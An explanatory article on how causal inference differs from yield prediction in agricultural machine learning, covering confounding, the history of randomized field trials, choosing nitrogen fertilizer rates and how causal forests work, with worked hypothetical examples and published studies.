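# Causal explanation and prediction in agricultural AI

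## What a forecast tells a farmer and what a causal model adds

Agricultural AI is software that learns from farm data such as past yields, soil tests, satellite images and weather records. Most of it makes predictions. A yield model, for example, estimates how much wheat a field will produce weeks before harvest. Causal models use much the same data to estimate what would change if the farmer did something differently.

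A wheat grower deciding in spring whether another dose of nitrogen fertilizer is worth the money can ask how much the field will yield, or how much more it would yield with the extra dose than without it. If the harvest disappoints, the grower can also ask why. People easily shift from one question to another because all three concern the same field and the same spreadsheet seems to contain the answers.

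Statisticians treat prediction and causal inference as separate mathematical problems, though the two may share data and even algorithms. High predictive accuracy does not identify a causal effect, according to *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026). *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) also distinguishes prediction from "counterfactual prediction", which means predicting how things would have turned out had the world been different. A third kind of question, why something happened, is the least precisely defined. *Causality and Statistical Learning* (2010) traces the contrast between the effects of causes and the causes of effects back to John Stuart Mill. A researcher can study the effects of one action at a time, whereas a poor harvest has any number of causes. In practice, researchers usually break the "why" question into forward questions about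 the effects of particular actions, such as whether the field would have yielded more with earlier sowing or with more nitrogen.

### What each model estimates

A predictive model estimates an outcome from whatever measurements are associated with it. Write $Y$ for yield and $X$ for the measurements. Training searches a class of candidate functions $\mathscr{F}$ for the one with the smallest expected error,

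$$f^{\star} \in \arg\min_{f \in \mathscr{F}} \mathsf{E}\left[\ell(Y, f(X))\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a miss. If the penalty is the squared error, the ideal forecast is $\mathsf{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, the mean yield of fields with measurements $x$. The formula contains nothing about why $x$ and yield go together. A dense green canopy in May is a good sign, and a model can use it without anyone supposing that green paint would raise the harvest.

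A causal model describes how an outcome would change if someone changed one of its causes, so it needs notation for interventions. An intervention sets a variable by action, such as applying 150 kg of nitrogen per hectare, rather than observing the amount a farmer happened to apply. Let $T = 1$ if a field gets an extra dose of nitrogen and $T = 0$ if it does not. Every field has two potential outcomes: $Y(1)$, its yield with the extra dose, and $Y(0)$, its yield without it. The effect on that field is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. A field goes through a given season only once, so we can observe only one of these yields, and the other is called the counterfactual.

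Researchers therefore aim at means. The average effect is the mean difference over all fields studied,

$$\tau = \mathsf{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)],$$

and the field-specific effect is the same mean among fields with the same measured characteristics,

$$\tau(x) = \mathsf{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x].$$

The second name slightly overstates what the quantity measures, because two fields with identical soil tests may still respond differently. The quantity is still much more useful than $\tau$ alone. *From urn models to box models* (Lin, Dudoit and colleagues, 2024) repeats a textbook example in which a drug speeds up recovery by two months for half the patients and slows it by two months for the rest. The drug's average effect is zero, but a doctor wants to know which patients it helps.

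Confounding is the main obstacle to estimating either quantity from ordinary farm records. A confounder is something that affects both the farmer's choice and the outcome. Soil quality is the obvious example, since farmers know their soils and fertilize accordingly.

### Two soils and one fertilizer

A hypothetical district has 200 wheat fields, 100 on good soil and 100 on poor soil. At the usual low rate of nitrogen, good soil yields 8 tonnes per hectare (t/ha) and poor soil yields 5. An extra dose adds 0.5 t/ha on good soil and 1.5 on poor soil. The farmers roughly know this, so they give the extra dose to 20 of the good fields and 80 of the poor ones.

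| | Good soil | Poor soil | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| With extra nitrogen | 20 fields at 8.5 t/ha | 80 fields at 6.5 t/ha | mean 6.9 t/ha |
| Without | 80 fields at 8.0 t/ha | 20 fields at 5.0 t/ha | mean 7.4 t/ha |
| Difference | +0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 |

An analyst with records of nitrogen and yield, but not of soil, would find 6.9 t/ha with the extra dose and 7.4 without it. Nitrogen seems to cost the crop half a tonne. Its true average effect is a gain of 1.0 t/ha, the mean of 0.5 and 1.5 over equal numbers of fields. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and a little algebra shows where it comes from:

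$$\mathsf{E}[Y \mid T{=}1] - \mathsf{E}[Y \mid T{=}0] = \mathsf{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T{=}1] + \big(\mathsf{E}[Y(0) \mid T{=}1] - \mathsf{E}[Y(0) \mid T{=}0]\big).$$

On the fields that got the extra dose, the nitrogen added 1.3 t/ha on average. The bracket is the difference between what the two groups would have yielded without it. The fertilized fields, which are mostly poor, would have yielded 5.6 t/ha and the others 7.4, a difference of −1.8. Adding this to 1.3 gives −0.5. The bias could as easily run the other way. If the farmers had favoured good soil and given the dose to 80 good fields and 20 poor ones, the same raw comparison would show a gain of 2.5 t/ha.

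The remedy here is to compare like with like. Within good soil the difference is 0.5, within poor soil it is 1.5, and weighting each by its share of the fields gives

$$\tau = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 1.0 \text{ t/ha}.$$

This works under two conditions. On each soil, some fields must have received the dose and others not (if every poor field had received it, there would be nothing to compare them with). Among fields on the same soil, the farmer's choice must also have no link to anything else that affects yield. The data cannot confirm this second condition, so someone who knows the district has to argue for it, often using a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects.

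Predictive models can still recover the effect of the fertilizer here if they account for soil. A random forest or a neural network with both soil type and nitrogen among its inputs would learn the four yields in the table, and subtracting its forecast without the dose from its forecast with it would give exactly 0.5 and 1.5 t/ha. Even the model without soil gives the best guess, 6.9 t/ha, when all we know about a field is that its owner applied extra nitrogen. But the difference between its guesses for fields with and without extra nitrogen is not the effect of the fertilizer.

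A model can have a good accuracy score and still make that mistake. In this district, soil type alone accounts for 82% of the variance in yield and nitrogen alone for about 6%. A model that ignored nitrogen would forecast 8.1 t/ha on good soil and 6.2 t/ha on poor soil, which would be fairly accurate but useless for the decision at hand. Automatic selection of inputs can make the problem worse. In *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data*, Henningsen, Low and colleagues (2025) warn agricultural economists about methods such as the lasso, which keeps the variables that are most useful for prediction. The lasso tends to drop a variable that is highly correlated with others it has kept, and the dropped variable may be the confounder. They conclude that most machine learning methods are unsuitable for estimating causal effects directly, even when the data include every confounder.

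If the extra nitrogen costs as much as 0.8 t of grain per hectare, it makes a net gain of 0.7 t/ha on poor soil and a net loss of 0.3 t/ha on good soil. An adviser who knew only the average effect of 1.0 t/ha would recommend it everywhere, for a mean profit of 0.2 t/ha across the district. Applying it only on poor soil would raise the mean profit to 0.35 t/ha. The farmers, who apply it on 80 poor fields and 20 good ones, already make 0.25 t/ha, which is more than they would make by following the adviser. Their good judgment about where to apply it also biases the raw comparison.

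### When a forecast is enough

Many farm decisions don't need a causal model. The economics paper *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) gives a clear account of which ones. It contrasts a person facing a drought who is considering paying for a rain dance with a person who sees clouds and is considering taking an umbrella. A study of rain would help both, but the first person needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while the second needs to know only the chance of rain.

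Their formula separates the two needs. Let $D$ be the decision, $Y$ the uncertain outcome and $\pi(D, Y)$ the payoff. A small change in the decision changes the payoff by

$$\frac{d\pi}{dD} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial D}(Y)}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial D}}_{\text{causation}}.$$

An umbrella has no influence on the rain, so $\partial Y / \partial D$ is zero and the causal part disappears. The remaining part depends on how much it will rain, which a forecast can predict. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a model for such decisions needs only a low error, and that its coefficients do not have to be unbiased or causal.

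Booking storage for the harvest is an umbrella decision. Renting a silo does nothing to the crop, and the grower needs to know only how many tonnes are coming. Harvesting before rain is nearly one. The date of the harvest does not move the rain, and the cost of wet grain is familiar, so the forecast decides. (Waiting does also change the moisture and ripeness of the grain, but growers understand that effect well enough.)

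For fertilizing, with grain at a price $p$ and nitrogen at a cost $c$ per unit, the payoff is $pY - cD$, and the formula reduces to $-c + p\,\partial Y/\partial D$, which does not contain the level of yield. A perfect forecast of the harvest therefore would not settle whether to apply another kilogram, unless it also carried information about how yield responds to nitrogen. Deciding whether to spray usually requires knowing both how bad the pest will be and how much of the damage the spray would prevent.

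Establishing that a decision is of the umbrella type takes some care. The main example in Kleinberg and colleagues is medical. The benefits of hip and knee replacements build up over years, so an operation on someone who dies soon afterwards is futile, and a mortality forecast could be used to redirect it to another patient. Using records of 98,090 American patients who had the surgery in 2010, they predicted deaths between one and twelve months after the operation. They left out the first month because the surgery itself may have caused some of those deaths, and the forecast would then have included an effect of the decision. In their simulation, giving the operations of the riskiest tenth to other eligible patients averted 10,512 futile procedures and freed 158 million dollars a year. That result also depends on a causal assumption, that the riskiest patients would not have benefited unusually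 from surgery. The team could check this only indirectly, through signs such as earlier visits for joint pain.

### Urns, cards and wheat plots

The notation of potential outcomes and the practice of randomizing both grew out of field trials. In 1923 Jerzy Neyman published a paper in a Polish agricultural journal, later translated into English as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, 1990). He considered a field of $m$ plots and several crop varieties, and assigned each variety $i$ an "unknown potential yield" $U_{ik}$ on each plot $k$. He pictured one urn per variety, containing a ball for each plot with the potential yield written on it. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn makes that plot's balls vanish from all the others, because a plot sown with one variety cannot also be used to measure the yield of another.

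Splawa-Neyman used this model to show that the difference between two observed averages is, in expectation, the true difference between the varieties over the whole field. The error of the comparison was harder to estimate because its formula contains the correlation between the yields of two varieties on the same plot, which no experiment can measure directly. He advised setting the correlation to one, which if anything exaggerates the error. He added that all of this applies to fertilizers as well.

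Lin and colleagues note that the paper did not propose assigning plots at random, although its urn model is mathematically equivalent to doing so. The paper also went largely unnoticed. According to *The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics* (2020), models of this type reached the leading statistics journals in the 1930s but began to be widely used only in the 1980s.

The argument for physical randomization came from Ronald Fisher. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, tells how Sir John Russell, director of the Rothamsted research station in England, invited the young mathematician in 1919 to find out whether he could get more information from the station's records than its staff had. The difficulty was uneven soil, which Fisher (1932), in *Principles of Plot Experimentation in Relation to the Statistical Interpretation*, illustrates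 with an acre of wheat that two researchers, Mercer and Hall, had chosen for its uniform look, treated identically and harvested in 500 small plots. Even after smoothing, yields ranged from about 27 bushels per acre in the weak areas to about 37 in the strong ones, a difference of some 30% of the mean. Variation that large can easily hide the effect of a fertilizer that adds a tenth to the yield. By the mid-1920s farmers already accepted that artificial fertilizers worked, so differences of that size mattered. Rothamsted Research's *Methods of Field Experimentation* (1926) observes that five or ten per cent could decide between profit and loss, while the older trials were liable to errors of at least ten per cent in any one year, and the exact size of the error was unknown.

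Suppose a lottery, rather than the farmers, picks the 100 fields in the invented district that get extra nitrogen, and let $k$ be the number of those fields with good soil. The raw difference in yield is $-1.5 + 0.05k$ t/ha. When the farmers chose, $k$ was 20, which gave −0.5. Under the lottery $k$ averages 50, which gives the true effect of 1.0, and the standard deviation of the result is about 0.18 t/ha. The lottery doesn't require anyone to record the soil or know that it matters. If someone does know, it is better to hold a separate lottery for each soil, with 50 winners in each, which removes the error entirely in this simplified district.

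Fisher called that last step local control. At Rothamsted, staff divided the land into strips, or blocks, each with one plot of every treatment. They wrote the possible arrangements on cards, shuffled them and drew one. The method was expensive, since a single experiment might take 50 to 80 plots, but Rothamsted Research judged that it gave experts much better material for advising farmers. *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926) set out the principles, and Speed calls it the first careful discussion of randomization. He adds that Fisher could not then have pointed to one experiment successfully designed and analysed on these lines. That does not quite match the station's own report for 1925–26, which refers to two years' experience with the methods.

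According to *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014), Neyman considered randomization one of Fisher's most valuable achievements. William Gosset, who published as "Student", was less convinced. He preferred regular layouts, which spread the treatments evenly over the field and can be more precise. Statisticians still disagree. *Fisher's ideas and the design of field experiments* (Piepho, 2026) describes laying a regular pattern of five treatments over the Mercer and Hall wheat data, where every true difference between treatments is zero. The estimated error and the rate of false positives were both wrong for the regular layout but right for randomized layouts. Speed, however, thinks Gosset was correct that the gain in precision outweighed the theoretical flaw, at least for the half-drill strip method Gosset defended. Regular layouts remain common in trials on working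 farms.

Speed also objects that randomization deals with differences among plots in one field and one season, which are often far smaller than the differences between years or places. The report of even a flawless trial may therefore be a poor guide for a farmer planning next spring's crop.

### The case for causal machine learning

Most farm data are observational rather than experimental. Satellites, sensors and farm software record what farmers chose to do, so the data are confounded by whatever influenced those choices. In *Causal Machine Learning for Sustainable Agroecosystems*, Sitokonstantinou, Díaz Salas-Porras and colleagues (2024) argue that agriculture should combine the two approaches, using machine learning to handle many variables and causal inference to reason about interventions.

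The revised version, *Causal Machine Learning for Sustainable Agriculture*, which appeared at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, argues that ordinary machine learning on farms often cannot explain how interventions affect outcomes and does not reliably carry over to other regions and ways of farming. To address these problems, it proposes estimating those effects and building forecasts on relationships that stay stable from place to place.

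The two-soil district illustrates the second half of that proposal. Suppose the forecasting model that lacks soil data were used in a neighbouring district with the same soils, where farmers spread extra nitrogen without regard to soil. It would still forecast 7.4 t/ha without the extra dose and 6.9 with it, but the actual means there would be 6.5 and 7.5. The forecasts would be wrong because they reflected the first district's farming habits as well as the agronomy, and only the habits differ between the districts. A model with both soil and nitrogen as inputs would still be accurate in the neighbouring district, but it would fail in a district with a third type of soil.

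*Precrop Payoffs* (2025), a study of crop rotation in major grain regions, uses a causal forest, an adaptation of the random forest that estimates both the average effect of a practice and how that effect varies with measured conditions such as rainfall and temperature. There is some reason to trust the method in this setting, because earlier estimates for corn grown after soybean, made with a causal forest and satellite data, had a statistically significant positive correlation with the results of randomized field trials. The correlation does not show that the estimates were the right size, since estimates twice the size of the true effects would also correlate with the trial results.

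How much of this is new is debatable. Henningsen and colleagues regard causal machine learning as an extension of established econometric methods, with a learning algorithm replacing some of their parts. It relaxes assumptions about the shape of relationships, which is valuable with crops, but still assumes that the analyst has measured the confounders. In the two-soil district, a causal forest without soil data would estimate that nitrogen lowers yield.

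The definition of the action can also cause problems. In *Translating causal models into environmental practice* (2026), Sitokonstantinou gives the example of digital advice services, whose evaluators often code "adoption of advice" as yes or no. A farmer may follow half of a recommendation, try it in one corner of the farm first, or hold back because the season looks risky. The estimate then describes the effect of adoption as the analyst defined it, which may not be what any of the farmers did.

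## Choosing a fertilizer rate: predicted yield and estimated response

The level of yield has no bearing on whether one more kilogram of nitrogen pays, and the same holds for the choice of a whole rate. Both depend on the yield response, meaning the change in yield that the nitrogen causes. Write $x$ for the nitrogen rate in kilograms per hectare, $f(x)$ for the yield the field would give at that rate, $p$ for the price of a kilogram of grain and $w$ for the price of a kilogram of nitrogen. Leaving aside costs that are the same at every rate, the profit per hectare is

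$$\pi(x) = p\,f(x) - w\,x,$$

and it peaks at the rate $x^{*}$ where its derivative is zero:

$$p\,f'(x^{*}) = w, \qquad \text{or} \qquad f'(x^{*}) = \frac{w}{p}.$$

This is the economically optimal rate, at which the last kilogram of nitrogen just pays for itself. Profit peaks there because nitrogen has diminishing returns. The yield curve always flattens at higher rates, according to *The economics of nitrogen in agriculture* (2018), a post on Pannell Discussions, the blog of the Australian agricultural economist David Pannell.

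A hypothetical wheat field yields $f(x) = 4000 + 25x - 0.08x^2$ kilograms per hectare when $x$ kg/ha of nitrogen is applied, and a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 5 kg of grain. The optimal rate is 125 kg/ha, where the slope of the curve, $25 - 0.16x$, falls to 5. Yield keeps rising until 156 kg/ha, but the last 31 kg of nitrogen cost more than the grain they add is worth. If the constant were 7000 instead of 4000, the yield forecast would rise by three tonnes per hectare, but the optimal rate would still be 125 kg/ha.

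### Why an accurate yield model can give the wrong rate

Agronomists have long estimated the curve from trials. Heady, Pesek and Brown (1955) treated the choice of fertilizer rate as a profit-maximization problem in an Iowa research bulletin. *Near-Optimal Nitrogen Recommendations for Precision Agriculture via Sequential Screening and Hierarchical Refinement* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to apply several rates, fit a quadratic curve (sometimes one that levels off into a plateau) and solve for the optimum. Some researchers then train random forests and similar models to predict the optimum from soil, weather and management. These are predictive models with a causal target, because each optimum in their training data comes from a trial that estimated the effect of fertilizer on yield.

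Most yield models learn from yields, and training on squared error favours whichever model gets the level of yield right. The slope comes along as a by-product. *automodel* (2026), a paper on automated model discovery, takes the opposite course for winter wheat. It discards the absolute yields and looks for a formula linking *relative* yield to nitrogen rates between 0 and 150 pounds per acre, because the choice of rate depends on the shape of that curve. (Someone still has to put the scale back before comparing the slope with prices.)

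Two models can predict nearly the same yields and still lead to very different fertilizer rates. Suppose the data cover only nitrogen rates from 100 to 150 kg/ha. One model fits a line that rises by 4 kg of grain per kilogram of nitrogen, the other fits a line that rises by 6 kg, and the lines cross at 125 kg/ha. Their predictions never differ by more than 50 kg/ha (0.05 t/ha) in this range. But a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 5 kg of grain. With a slope of 4, each added kilogram loses money and the best rate in the range is 100 kg/ha, while with a slope of 6, each added kilogram makes money and the best rate is 150 kg/ha.

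In *Predicting site-specific economic optimal nitrogen rate using machine learning methods*, de Lara, Mieno and colleagues (2023) used data from 20 nitrogen trials on wheat and barley to compare a random forest with a generalized additive model, which adds up a smooth curve for each input. Machine learning predicted yield with an average error of 13.7%, or 624 kg/ha. The two models were similarly accurate but gave widely different optimal nitrogen rates.

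A wrong slope barely changes an error of that size. Suppose the true slope is 6, the trial spreads its rates evenly between 100 and 150, and a model with the right slope has a root mean squared error of 624 kg/ha. A model with a slope of 4 would have an error of 624.7 kg/ha. No one comparing the models' accuracy would notice the difference, but the wrong slope changes the recommendation by 50 kg.

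### What the wrong rate costs

The mistake may not cost much. If the true response is the quadratic curve above, with its optimum at 125, a farmer who applies 100 or 150 loses the equivalent of 50 kg of grain per hectare. That is less than 1% of the 5,250 kg that remain at the optimum after paying for the nitrogen. The slope of the profit curve is zero at its peak, so the loss from a small error grows with the square of the error:

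$$\pi(x^{*}) - \pi(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,\lvert f''(x^{*})\rvert\,(x - x^{*})^2.$$

An error of 50 kg would cost four times as much, 200 kg of grain.

Pannell (2006), in *Flat Earth Economics*, argued that economists overemphasize the optimum, since even large departures from it often change the payoff very little. His example in Pannell Discussions' *Thinking like an economist 24* (2006) is lime on acidic soil in Western Australia. The most profitable rate was 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but anything from 1.8 to 4.3 came within 5% of the maximum profit. Applying no lime was far worse. According to the blog post on nitrogen, the range of near-optimal rates is usually wide for nitrogen too, so precision agriculture will usually gain little by adjusting the rate from one part of a field to another.

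This is a strong reason not to worry about a model being 20 kg out. The response curve is still necessary, though, because a farmer can only rely on the flat range after someone has found it. Pannell recommends studying where the range lies and how wide it is, which requires estimating the response over a broad span of rates.

A flat profit curve is different from a flat yield curve. Profit is flat near the optimum because the value of the extra grain roughly equals the cost of the extra nitrogen. Where yield has levelled off, there is no extra grain, so each additional kilogram of nitrogen reduces profit by its full price. Profit also doesn't account for the nitrogen that ends up in rivers. Because profit is flat near the optimum, a farmer can apply moderately less nitrogen to protect rivers or reduce risk and lose little profit.

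### One wheat trial and 1,020 models

In an on-farm precision experiment, a farm's own machinery applies inputs at planned, varying rates across a working field. Tanaka, Heuvelink and colleagues (2024) used one in *Can machine learning models provide accurate fertilizer recommendations?* to measure how much the recommended rate depends on the choice of model.

In the 2019–20 season, a farming company in Gifu, Japan, grew winter wheat with two fertilizers. It spread a slow-release basal fertilizer just before sowing, at 0, 270, 360, 450 or 540 kg of product per hectare, and a top-dressing in early March, at 0, 222, 296, 370 or 444 kg per hectare. Few plots went without fertilizer, because the yield loss would have been expensive. The farmer doubted that the spreader could switch rates smoothly between small plots, so part of the land had a checkerboard of treatments and the rest had a coarser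 split-plot layout. A combine harvester with a sensor measured the yield, which the team averaged over 5 by 5 metre cells. After they removed the field edges and the strips where the spreader was changing rates, 970 cells remained.

The team also took 52 soil samples, measured eight properties such as acidity, available phosphorus and mineralizable nitrogen, and interpolated them to the cells. These eight properties can form 255 sets of inputs. The team trained four algorithms on each set, which produced 1,020 models of the same wheat. The algorithms were a random forest, XGBoost (which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones), support vector regression and a neural network. For every cell and every model, the team then tried fertilizer rates in steps of 5 kg, within the range of the trial, and kept the most profitable combination.

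The estimated optimal rates varied a lot. At a given spot, their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was between 13.3 and 31.5% for the basal fertilizer and between 14.2 and 30.5% for the top-dressing. Averaged over the soil sets, the random forest's basal rates ranged from 270 to 427 kg/ha across the field, and the neural network's from 348 to 538 kg/ha. The team looked closely at six randomly chosen locations, and at some of them, some models gave the lowest rate as optimal while the others gave the highest.

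The farmer's choices cannot be the main explanation, because this was a designed experiment and the trial plan set the rate on each plot, rather than the farmer's opinion of the soil. Good soil may have coincided with high rates in some places by chance, but every model used the same 970 cells.

In the earlier example, yields differed little between top-dressing rates of 222 and 444 kg/ha. At the farm's prices, going from the lower rate to the higher costs $133 per hectare and breaks even if it adds about 115 kg of grain. A small difference in the gain a model predicts can therefore move its recommendation from one end of the range to the other, and a model that predicts yield quite well can still put the gain on the wrong side of the break-even point. If the extra top-dressing does nothing, a farmer who follows a model that recommends the higher rate loses the whole $133 per hectare.

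The random forest predicted yield best, and its recommended rates hardly changed with the set of soil variables. Tanaka and colleagues don't choose it on those grounds, because nobody can observe the true optimal rate and a model's recommendations may be consistent but wrong. They also doubt that averaging the models' recommendations would help where the models disagree, because few of them support the average rate. The average is indeed a poor estimate of the optimal rate, but it can still be a useful hedge. In the two-line example, a farmer who applies 125 kg/ha loses 25 kg of grain whichever line is true, while a farmer who chooses the wrong end loses 50 kg.

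Estimated gains over the farm's usual uniform rates ran from $150 to $660 per hectare, depending on the model. All of these estimates are doubtful grounds for buying a variable-rate spreader, because each comes from the same model that chose the rates. The search selects the rates that the model predicts will be most profitable, so the model's errors tend to inflate the estimated gain. The usual rates were also within the range searched, so the predicted gain could hardly have been negative. To check the gain, the farm would need a second trial with the recommended rates on some strips and the usual rate on others.

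The trial covered one season and a small area. Tanaka and colleagues expect the algorithms to agree more closely if they have more training data, but don't say how much the optimum would change in another year.

### Pooling trials from different farms

Combining fields provides more data, but it can reintroduce confounding even when every field had a proper experiment. The largest source of such trials is the Data Intensive Farm Management project. According to Mieno's *Data Intensive Farm Management (DIFM)*, the project runs input experiments mostly in the US Midwest and prepares recommendations for the owners of the fields.

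Researchers on the project divide a field into plots as wide as the farm's machinery and assign five to seven nitrogen rates in a Latin square, a layout that balances the rates across the rows and columns of the field. *The economic performances of different trial designs in on-farm precision experimentation* supports this choice with simulations, in which a Latin square that limited the jump in rate between neighbouring plots gave the highest average profit, and the least variable, in almost every scenario. Designs in which the rate changed gradually across the field usually did worse. Soil also changes gradually, so these designs make it harder to separate the effect of nitrogen from the effect of soil.

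Within a field, the nitrogen rate has no systematic link to the soil. But farmers choose the rate around which each trial varies, and they tend to choose higher rates for fields that have yielded well before. Du, Mieno and Bullock (2024), in *Measuring the Estimation Bias of Yield Response to N*, tested how this affects the estimated response. They fitted a quadratic curve twice to data from 47,405 small areas in 27 corn trials, run in 2021 and 2022 in four US states and Quebec. The first fit pooled all the data and adjusted for terrain and weather. The second added field fixed effects, a separate constant for each field, so that it estimated the curve only from differences within fields.

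The pooled curve was steeper than the curve with fixed effects. Its slope at zero nitrogen was 0.570, compared with 0.407, and its optimal rate was 225 pounds per acre (253 kg/ha), compared with 214 (240 kg/ha). This bias is in the opposite direction to the one in the two-soil district, as it would be if farmers applied more nitrogen to better soil.

The direction of the gap between the two estimates makes sense, but its size is uncertain. The slope of 0.407 has a standard error of 0.231, which is larger than the gap. Du and colleagues' bootstrap interval for the gap, obtained by refitting the models to resampled data, is 0.162 to 0.164, which looks far too narrow given that standard error. An excess of 11 pounds per acre would also probably fall within Pannell's flat range. The danger is larger with flexible models trained on many farms, where a slope that came from differences between fields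 would be much harder to detect. De Lara and colleagues found that even the direction of soil phosphorus and organic matter's influence on the results changed from field to field.

### How a causal forest works

While a random forest trained on yield splits the data to reduce error in predicted yield, a causal forest splits them where the response to fertilizer differs. In a fertilizer trial, it can therefore estimate how much grain a unit of fertilizer adds on each kind of ground. Current versions usually begin with double machine learning, which uses two ordinary predictive models to remove the variation in yield and fertilizer rate that the measured characteristics explain.

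$Y$ is again yield and $X$ the measured characteristics of the field, but the input $T$ can now be either a yes-or-no dose or a rate in kilograms. In the second case the effect $\tau(X)$ is a slope. The starting assumption is

$$Y = \tau(X)\,T + g(X) + \varepsilon, \qquad T = m(X) + \eta,$$

where $g(X)$ is the yield without the input, $m(X)$ is the amount of input that fields like this one get on average, and $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are whatever is left over, with mean zero. The expected yield of such fields is $\ell(X) = \tau(X)\,m(X) + g(X)$. Subtracting it from the first equation gives

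$$Y - \ell(X) = \tau(X)\,\big(T - m(X)\big) + \varepsilon.$$

The baseline $g(X)$ has dropped out. Under the remaining equation, a field with more input than expected should have more yield than expected, and the ratio of extra yield to extra input should equal the effect. *F-DACE* (2026), which applies the method to retail decisions, traces this step to work by Robinson in 1988.

In the two-soil district, the expected yield was 8.1 t/ha on good soil and 6.2 on poor. The expected dose, the share of fields that got the extra nitrogen, was 0.2 on good soil and 0.8 on poor.

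| | Yield minus expected yield | Dose minus expected dose | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good soil, with dose | +0.4 | +0.8 | 0.5 |
| Good soil, without | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Poor soil, with dose | +0.3 | +0.2 | 1.5 |
| Poor soil, without | −1.2 | −0.8 | 1.5 |

The ratios equal the true effects on the two soils. A single regression of leftover yield on leftover dose across all 200 fields gives a slope of 1.0, which is the true average effect, whereas the raw comparison gave −0.5.

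In practice the analyst has to estimate $\ell$ and $m$, typically with random forests, and the estimates will be somewhat wrong. Small errors in them have only a second-order influence on the estimated effect, a property called orthogonality. If the forecast of yield on good soil is 0.1 t/ha too low, the estimated effect there stays at 0.5. If the expected dose is also 0.1 too low, the estimated effect moves only to 0.53. *To Adopt or Not to Adopt* (2026), a study of the euro's effect on trade that follows the same steps, describes the method as reliable if either model is correct. In the simple regression used here, however, a perfect yield model combined with the same error in the expected dose gives 0.47. The dose model matters more, and in a randomized trial the experimenters know it from the design.

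The second step is to grow the trees. At each branch, the algorithm compares ways of dividing the fields by characteristics such as clay content, and tends to choose the division that makes the estimated effects of fertilizer on the two sides most different. A tree built to predict yield would tend to separate out a frost-prone hollow where every plot yields a tonne less. A causal tree would not, because the loss is the same with or without fertilizer and so doesn't change the estimated effect.

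Searching for differences in this way will also turn up some that are due to chance. When the algorithm singles out a group for its large response, part of that response is probably luck. Wager and Athey (2018), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, address this with a rule they call honesty, which uses one part of the data to choose the splits and a separate part to make the estimates within the groups. Medical researchers face the same problem with subgroups of patients, which is why trial protocols have to name the subgroups in advance.

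Finally the algorithm grows many trees on random subsamples and combines them. For a field with characteristics $x$, each field $i$ in the data gets a weight $\alpha_i(x)$ that is larger the more often the trees put the two in the same group. The estimate is a weighted version of the regression above,

$$\hat\tau(x) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\tilde Y_i\,\tilde T_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\tilde T_i^{\,2}},$$

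with $\tilde Y_i$ and $\tilde T_i$ standing for the leftover yield and leftover input. Wager and Athey proved that, under stated conditions, the estimates of their original forest settle on the true effect as the data grow, and they showed how to put confidence intervals around them. (That version compared fertilized and unfertilized outcomes within each group directly; the adjustment for expected input came in later work.) They needed theory because the ordinary check for a predictive model is missing. An analyst can hold back some fields and compare their yields with the forecasts, but no field in the held-back set comes with its true effect attached.

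### Tests of the causal forest

Simulation avoids that problem because researchers know the true response in data they generate. *Causal forest approach for site-specific input management via on-farm precision experimentation* (Mieno, Tanaka and colleagues, 2022) compares the causal forest with three methods trained to predict yield: a random forest, a boosted random forest and a convolutional neural network. In the code for the paper, Kakimoto, Mieno and colleagues generate fields whose characteristics vary smoothly from place to place, simulate a nitrogen trial on them and compute yields from a Mitscherlich-Baule function, a curve that flattens as it approaches a maximum. They repeat this 1,000 times.

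The causal forest estimated the optimal nitrogen rate best in every scenario tested. How the methods ranked on yield accuracy did not indicate how they ranked on accuracy for the optimal rate. According to Tanaka and colleagues, redundant or strongly correlated soil variables can lead a yield model to understate the influence of nitrogen. If several soil maps account for most of the variation in yield, a model that neglects the fertilizer loses little accuracy.

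Tanaka and colleagues note that simulated fields lack the wheel tracks, overlapping spreader passes, skipped strips and traces of earlier land use found on real farms. They suggest generating test data with crop simulation models, which compute growth day by day and can include the weather.

Real trials in Ghana gave the opposite ranking. *Modeling and explaining fertilizer effect heterogeneity on maize yield in Ghana* (Kouame, Heuvelink and Bindraban, December 2025) used 2,854 maize yields from randomized trials on research stations, 501 of them from unfertilized control plots. Pairing fertilized plots with their controls gave 10,916 differences in yield. The differences averaged 1.4 t/ha but ranged from a loss of 4.7 t/ha to a gain of 8.9 t/ha. The median was 2.8 t/ha in the dry Sudan Savannah and 0.9 t/ha in the zone between forest and savannah.

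They estimated the effect of fertilizer with three models. One boosted random forest predicted the paired differences directly. Another predicted yield, and they subtracted its prediction without fertilizer from its prediction with fertilizer. The third was a causal forest. Measured against the paired differences, the boosted forests had root mean squared errors of 1.17 and 1.23 t/ha, and the causal forest had an error of 1.30 t/ha. The boosted forests explained 32 to 38% of the variation, and the causal forest explained 24%.

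On this evidence, an agronomist in Ghana has no reason to prefer the causal forest for predicting where fertilizer will pay. It is less clear whether the causal forest is also worse at estimating the effect itself. The models were scored against the difference in yield between two single plots, which includes the random variation of both. Even a model that predicted every site's true mean response would miss most of these differences by a wide margin. The first boosted forest also trained on this kind of difference. Many pairs share a control plot, so a random split of the data could have put some of its test plots in its training pairs as well.

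The causal forest also had less information. Kouame and colleagues left out how the farmer placed the fertilizer, since an unfertilized plot has no placement, and they reduced the treatment to yes or no. "Yes" covered any rate from 45 kg of nitrogen per hectare upwards, in data where rates reached 250 kg. The researchers think this simplification weakened both the causal forest and the boosted forest trained on yield. It also means that the results concern whether to fertilize, and don't show how much yield each additional kilogram of nitrogen adds, which a farmer needs to know to choose a rate.

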